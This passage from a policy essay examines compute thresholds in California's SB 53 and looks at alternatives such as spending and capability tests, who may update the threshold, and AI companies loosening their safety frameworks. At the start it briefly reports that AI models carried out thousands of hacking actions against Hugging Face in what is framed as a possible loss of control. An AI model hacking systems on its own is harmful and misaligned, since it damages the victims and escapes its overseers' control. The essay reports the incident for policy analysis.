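McCandlish also said that relying on the threshold alone had left the attack on Hugging Face outside the rules. KQED names the models behind the attack as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not released. An analysis for the California State Assembly cites reporting that they carried out 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and July 13. McCandlish may be right about the threshold, but it is probably not the only reason the rules did not apply. Mission Local reports that the state said the attack did not meet SB 53's "reporting threshold", which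 could refer to computing power or to the requirement, described earlier, that a loss of control cause death or injury. If nobody was hurt, a lower compute threshold would not by itself have required OpenAI to report the attack as a loss of control.

Outsiders had no good way to discover the problem, because AI companies usually keep their training compute secret from competitors. In the LessWrong thread, commenter Vladimir Nesov recalls guessing that Anthropic first trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 operations, and now thinks some of them took less than 10^26. Four days before the disclosure, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, assumed when arguing about thresholds that leading models use about 10^27 operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

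### How long a compute threshold lasts

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less training compute. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of k each year, and that a model with that ability now uses r times the threshold. After t years, a new model with the same ability needs only r ÷ k^t times the threshold. It slips under when that ratio reaches 1, so:

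t = log r ÷ log k

For a model ten times over the threshold, with k = 3, this gives 1 ÷ 0.477, or about 2.1 years.

| Yearly fall in compute needed (k) | Model 3 times over | Model 10 times over |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 years | 3.3 years |
| 3 | 1.0 year | 2.1 years |
| 5 | 0.7 years | 1.4 years |
| 10 | 0.5 years | 1.0 year |

The usual estimate of k is about 3. In a 2024 study by Epoch AI, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated from models released between 2012 and 2023 that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, which makes k about 2.8. Their range for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, so the compute needed to match a model trained with ten times the threshold could fall below the threshold in 1.4 to 3.9 years. Later work at Epoch AI, based on benchmark scores, estimated a somewhat faster decline.

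Progress may have sped up since then. OpenAI has published figures on its models' pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before later stages of training such as reinforcement learning. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. k need not have risen sevenfold, because loss also falls when a company uses more compute or finds better data, and these figures come from one company's tests on its own code. Nesov guesses that new methods in 2026 made each operation about three times as effective, but that is a single jump, not a yearly rate. Still, if the acceleration lasts, two years is more likely to be too long than too short.

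The price of using AI is a poor guide to k. Prices also fall because chips get cheaper, companies undercut each other and engineers learn to run finished models more efficiently. None of this changes how many operations it took to train a model. If a drafter mistook a tenfold yearly fall in price for k, the threshold would seem to last one year instead of two.

If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year (k = 3), it would fall 243-fold in the five years between reviews. Five-year reviews are slow for an oil refinery, but they would make a compute threshold useless. An ability that needed 10^26 operations in October 2023 would need only about 3 × 10^24 by December 2026, so even a threshold of 10^25 would be three times too high to catch it.

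Whether that is a problem depends on the purpose of the threshold. If legislators want to cover dangerous abilities, the threshold has to fall as those abilities take less compute to produce. If they want to cover the few most advanced developers, it should follow the largest or most capable models and might rise. SB 53 mixes the two aims, because it targets catastrophic risk but directs officials to keep the definition of a frontier model "at the frontier". Much of the dispute over the remedies comes from this mix of aims.

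### Lowering the threshold or replacing it

When Anthropic supported SB 53, it called the bill's 10^26 threshold a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers' models, and California's AB 1 would make the same change. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals because he believes Anthropic trains models more efficiently, although he can't see the rivals' figures.

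Sacks objects that the lower figure would burden small companies. When a federal bill drafted by Anthropic leaked in October, he wrote that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). He later said that rich laboratories can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than start-ups. Safety advocates objected that the same draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised to revise it (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

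A rough calculation supports the word "eventually". If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, training a model with 10^25 operations takes about 7 million chip-hours and costs about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can already afford. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above that level by mid-2025. But Sacks's claim that 10^25 is a hundred times below the frontier looks wrong for most of Anthropic's 2026 models. His point about costs is also much weaker if the heavy duties apply only to large companies, as they do under SB 53, because a start-up above the threshold would then have only the lighter reporting duties.

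Another remedy is to drop the compute threshold and regulate companies instead. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed this in 2025, with yearly spending on AI research and development as a possible test. Such a test would cover everything a large developer builds, including efficient models and models it uses only internally. The federal FRONTIER Act already sorts developers partly by spending, though it also keeps the 10^26 threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* considered generic thresholds for developers undesirable in most cases. A spending test can cover a company that spends billions on harmless products, and it misses a small team that finds a cheap way to build something dangerous. Accountants would also have to decide which salaries and chips count as spending on AI research.

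A legislator could also make coverage depend on what a model can do. This criterion is the most closely related to the danger, but nobody can test a model's capabilities until it exists, so the developer can't tell before training whether the law will cover it. The measurement problems described earlier also apply here, including tests that become too easy.

A limit could use pretraining loss, which companies can forecast before they train a model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on loss, and pass each one only when they understand and can monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but finds drawbacks to using it as a limit. Reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems, does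 not affect pretraining loss, so a developer could make a model much more capable without changing its loss. A law would also need one secret set of text on which to measure every company's models, and OpenAI currently draws its set from its own code.

Three invented models show how the remedies differ:

| Model | 10^26 threshold | 10^25 threshold | $1 billion in yearly AI spending | Capability test |
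|---|---|---|---|---|
| A large laboratory's most capable model, 6 × 10^25 FLOP | Misses it | Covers it | Covers it | Covers it after testing |
| A start-up's harmless translation model, 2 × 10^25 FLOP | Leaves it alone | Covers it | Leaves it alone | Leaves it alone after testing |
| A small team's dangerous model, 8 × 10^24 FLOP | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Covers it, if someone tests it |

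A spending test works best for the first two models, which are probably the more common cases at present. The third would require a regulator that can designate individual models, as the European Commission can. A drafter could therefore apply the duties to any developer above a spending threshold, keep a compute threshold for companies that spend less, and let the regulator add a model when there is evidence that it has dangerous abilities. Companies would also find it harder to avoid the duties deliberately, because they would have to stay under both thresholds. The drawback is that a small company would have to check three tests instead of one.

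### Who may change the number

In the EU, the Commission can change the 10^25 threshold by a delegated act, a legal measure adopted under powers granted by the legislature. The AI Act requires it to do so when better algorithms or more efficient hardware make this necessary. The European Parliament and the member states' governments don't have to pass a new law, but they have three months to object, which they can extend by another three.

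California's legislature kept the power to update SB 53's definition of a covered developer. An early version of the bill would have let the attorney general adjust the definition by regulation, but legislators replaced that power with a yearly report to the legislature, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the Department of Technology must recommend by January 1 each year, beginning in 2027, whether to update the definitions. It must consider thresholds in international standards and federal law, and input from academics, companies and the open-source community. If a federal law adopts a definition, the department must align its recommendation with that definition as far as SB 53's purposes allow.

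The department must also weigh advance notice, simplicity and outside verification, as described earlier, and these criteria conflict. McCandlish's disclosure showed how hard it is for outsiders to verify compute. A capability test is easier to verify if outsiders can use the model, but it gives developers no advance notice. Spending is easy to forecast, and auditors already check companies' accounts, so spending may satisfy the criteria better than compute or a capability test.

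The California Department of Technology can recommend a new threshold this winter, but it stopped taking public input on June 1, six months before the disclosure. The legislature then has to act. If it passed a bill in September 2027 that took effect the following January, the change would come a year after the recommendation. At k = 3, the new threshold would already be three times weaker than the department intended. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* supports the law's limited reach but says the law's value will depend on whether California keeps updating the definition of "frontier". The Carnegie report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues also treats which companies to cover as a choice California still has to make.

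Legislators have a reason to keep the power to change the threshold themselves. An agency could lower it and impose duties on hundreds of companies that no elected official voted to cover, or an agency friendly to industry could raise it enough to exempt every company. But the Commission's power to change the threshold is subject to a veto, and California could give its legislature a similar veto over an agency's changes.

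The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* would have relied more on regulation. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency could have redefined which models the law covered. The old definition would have stayed in force until the agency acted, the same default that left old pollution limits in place. The bill would also have raised its dollar figures with inflation. Because computing has been getting cheaper, the $100 million cost test would have excluded ever larger models each year.

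A drafter could reverse the default, as Congress did for hazardous waste. For example, the compute threshold could fall by a factor of three every January unless the department published evidence for a different number. It would fall from 10^26 to about 3.3 × 10^25 after one year and 1.1 × 10^25 after two. This would make Sacks's objection more serious, since the threshold would automatically reach smaller and smaller companies. The law would therefore need a spending or revenue test as well. SB 27's quarterly review of its cap on research computing is faster, but it gives officials far more discretion.

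### Frameworks that companies have loosened

A process duty has no number to go out of date, but what it requires can weaken without any change to the statute. Under SB 53, the companies' own frameworks set much of what is required. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework to say that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Its conditions for doing so included disclosing the change publicly and keeping its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The same revision removed persuasion from the dangers the framework had to track.

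Anthropic narrowed a security commitment in May 2025, shortly before releasing a model to which the commitment applied. The company no longer promised that its safeguards would stop theft by employees who already had access to the systems holding the model's weights. When it replaced its safety framework in February 2026, it dropped a promise not to train more capable models without adequate safeguards ready. Anthropic argued that stopping on its own would not help if less careful competitors continued. The new framework is stricter about evidence, however, because it commits the company to publishing regular risk reports, which gave METR material to review.

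Some of these changes may have been sensible. A company that finds a safeguard useless should be able to drop it, and nobody knew in 2023 which promises would prove practical. But a company can make the same kind of change because its next model is about to put it in breach of a promise, and the new framework will not show which reason applied. The justification that SB 53 requires may not show it either, because the law doesn't define what counts as a good one.

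The Clean Water Act's rule against weaker permits suggests how to tell the cases apart. A law could let a developer weaken a commitment only if the developer has new evidence about the risk or the safeguard, or has genuinely tried to meet the commitment and failed. A competitor's behaviour would not be a sufficient reason. Under this rule, Anthropic would have had to show that theft by insiders was less likely than it had thought, or that its safeguards could not prevent it. OpenAI could not have relaxed a requirement merely because a rival had released something dangerous.

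A rule against loosening safety promises would lead companies to promise less in the first place. The Clean Water Act avoids this problem because the government writes the permit. An AI law would similarly need the state to set the minimum, as California's Government Operations Agency has recommended, and the rule would need to cover that minimum as well as the companies' promises. A developer could still experiment with stricter safeguards if the law let it label them as trials and end them after a fixed period.
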